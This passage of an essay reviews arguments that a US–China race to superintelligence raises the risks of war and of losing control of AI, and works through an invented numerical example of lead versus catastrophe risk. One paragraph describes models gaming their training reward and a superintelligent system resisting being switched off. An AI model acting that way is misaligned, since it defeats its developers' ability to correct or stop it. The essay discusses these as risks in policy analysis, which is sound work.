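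A race could also lead to war. Generals who fear a faster enemy may let AI make more decisions, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. Governments also cannot count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race is self-defeating because the more power superintelligence would give its owner, the more reason others have to stop its construction by force.

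Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Policymakers might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack. But the risk of attack would rise if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

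The third danger is that nobody keeps control of the AI. Developers train models by rewarding them for behavior that looks right, and a model can learn to get the reward in ways its developers did not intend. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals could harm people without hostility, for example by taking resources they need, and it would have reason to resist being switched off. Safe systems take longer to build, so competitors in a hurry may skip the safety work. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning co-written by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission on AI, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

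The paper makes a good case that a country can increase its lead while becoming less safe. If an AI system escapes control, it matters little which country was six months ahead. But the paper gathers other people's arguments and forecasts, and does not estimate how much a race would raise the risk. The third danger it describes depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon and on alignment being difficult. Someone who doubts either will be much less worried, though the survey suggests that many researchers cannot rule them out.

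It also depends on the judgment that China is not yet racing. If China were already doing everything it could to build superintelligence first, American restraint would not prevent a race, though it might still make an accident in an American laboratory less likely. Better relations with China also would not remove all the pressure on American companies, which Ó hÉigeartaigh says are mostly racing each other. Abiri's objection to deregulation does not have this weakness, because American rules could also slow the race between American companies.

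One recommendation in the paper should appeal even to people who want to stay ahead. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these controls too. Similarly, an American company could give Chinese developers a method for keeping a model under control. Americans would gain from this unless the method also made Chinese models much more capable, even though it might look like help for a rival by a relative measure.

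### Whether talk of a race can start one

Suppose China was not racing to AGI in 2024, but American officials kept insisting that it was and promised to win. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States intended to dominate them, and might start an AGI program in response. American officials could then cite that program as proof that they had been right.

Some evidence supports parts of this process. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump released the Action Plan. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan wrote that geopolitical rivalry was destroying trust and making it hard to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The Shanghai remark is only one anecdote,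 though, and Chinese writers have a reason to blame Washington.

Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions lead China to look for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly over Taiwan, and each response prompts another. This effect comes mostly from actions rather than rhetoric, since Chinese leaders would have wanted their own chips after the 2022 controls even if Biden's officials had never spoken of a race.

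In July 2025 American talk and action moved in opposite directions, which helps separate their effects. Trump's officials spoke of dominance while reopening sales of the H20 chip to China. If only restrictions mattered, Beijing should have welcomed the sales, but it discouraged them, reportedly in part because of Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted". This is the clearest case of American language affecting Chinese policy. However, it concerned dependence on foreign chips, not a race to AGI, and Beijing also had security concerns about the H20.

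Better evidence for a self-fulfilling race would include:

- Chinese documents or officials citing American talk of dominance as the reason for a new AGI program
- state control over much of the country's computing power, soon after such talk
- leading Chinese companies ending their open-weight releases and keeping research secret on government orders
- money moving from the use of AI in industry to the training of a few very large models.

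The timing would matter, because a breakthrough at an American company could also push China into racing, regardless of what anyone in Washington had said. The evidence so far is mixed. Amadori and colleagues note that China has reportedly warned its leading AI experts to avoid traveling to the United States, which suggests growing secrecy. But Chinese companies were still releasing their best models openly in the summer of 2026, and a government racing to AGI would probably have stopped them.

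### An invented example

Suppose a president has to choose between two policies. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 months | 6 months |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 10% | 4% |
| Rank by relative advantage | First | Second |
| Rank by absolute outcome | Second | First |

A is better by the relative-advantage criterion because its lead is twice as long, but B is better by the absolute-outcome criterion because it avoids a catastrophe in six more cases out of 100.

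Someone who cares about both the lead and the risk of catastrophe has to decide how much risk to accept for a longer lead. Policy A adds six months of lead and six percentage points of risk, or one point per extra month. If the catastrophe would kill millions of people, that is a lot of risk to accept for being ahead. It might be justified if the extra months prevented something just as bad.

The example can include that possibility by assuming that a smaller lead makes a hostile power more likely to win, meaning that it gains lasting control over other countries. It also assumes that such a victory would be as bad as the catastrophe and that the two cannot both happen, so their chances can be added. The chance of a hostile victory is 2 percent under policy A, and the result depends on the chance under policy B.

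| Chance of hostile victory under B | Total chance of disaster under A | Total chance of disaster under B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 6% | B |
| 5% | 12% | 9% | B |
| 8% | 12% | 12% | Neither |
| 12% | 12% | 16% | A |

A's extra risk of catastrophe is six percentage points, so the ranking reverses if the smaller lead raises the chance of a hostile victory by more than six points. If a hostile victory would be only half as bad as the catastrophe, the increase would have to exceed 12 points. Someone who thinks people could eventually overthrow a hostile government, but could never undo human extinction, would require an even larger increase.

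Both sides of this disagreement can use the absolute-outcome criterion, because they want to avoid the same disasters and differ on how likely and how bad each one is. The length of the lead matters to them only because it affects the chances of those disasters. A month's difference might matter a great deal in a military crisis and hardly at all otherwise.

The president could also choose policy A and then use six months of its lead for safety work, as Aschenbrenner suggested. The lead would shrink to six months, the same as under B. If the hostile power's chances depended only on the lead, they would also be the same as under B. The plan would then be better than B if the safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to below 4 percent. A president who judged success only by the lead would never try this plan, because it shortens the lead.
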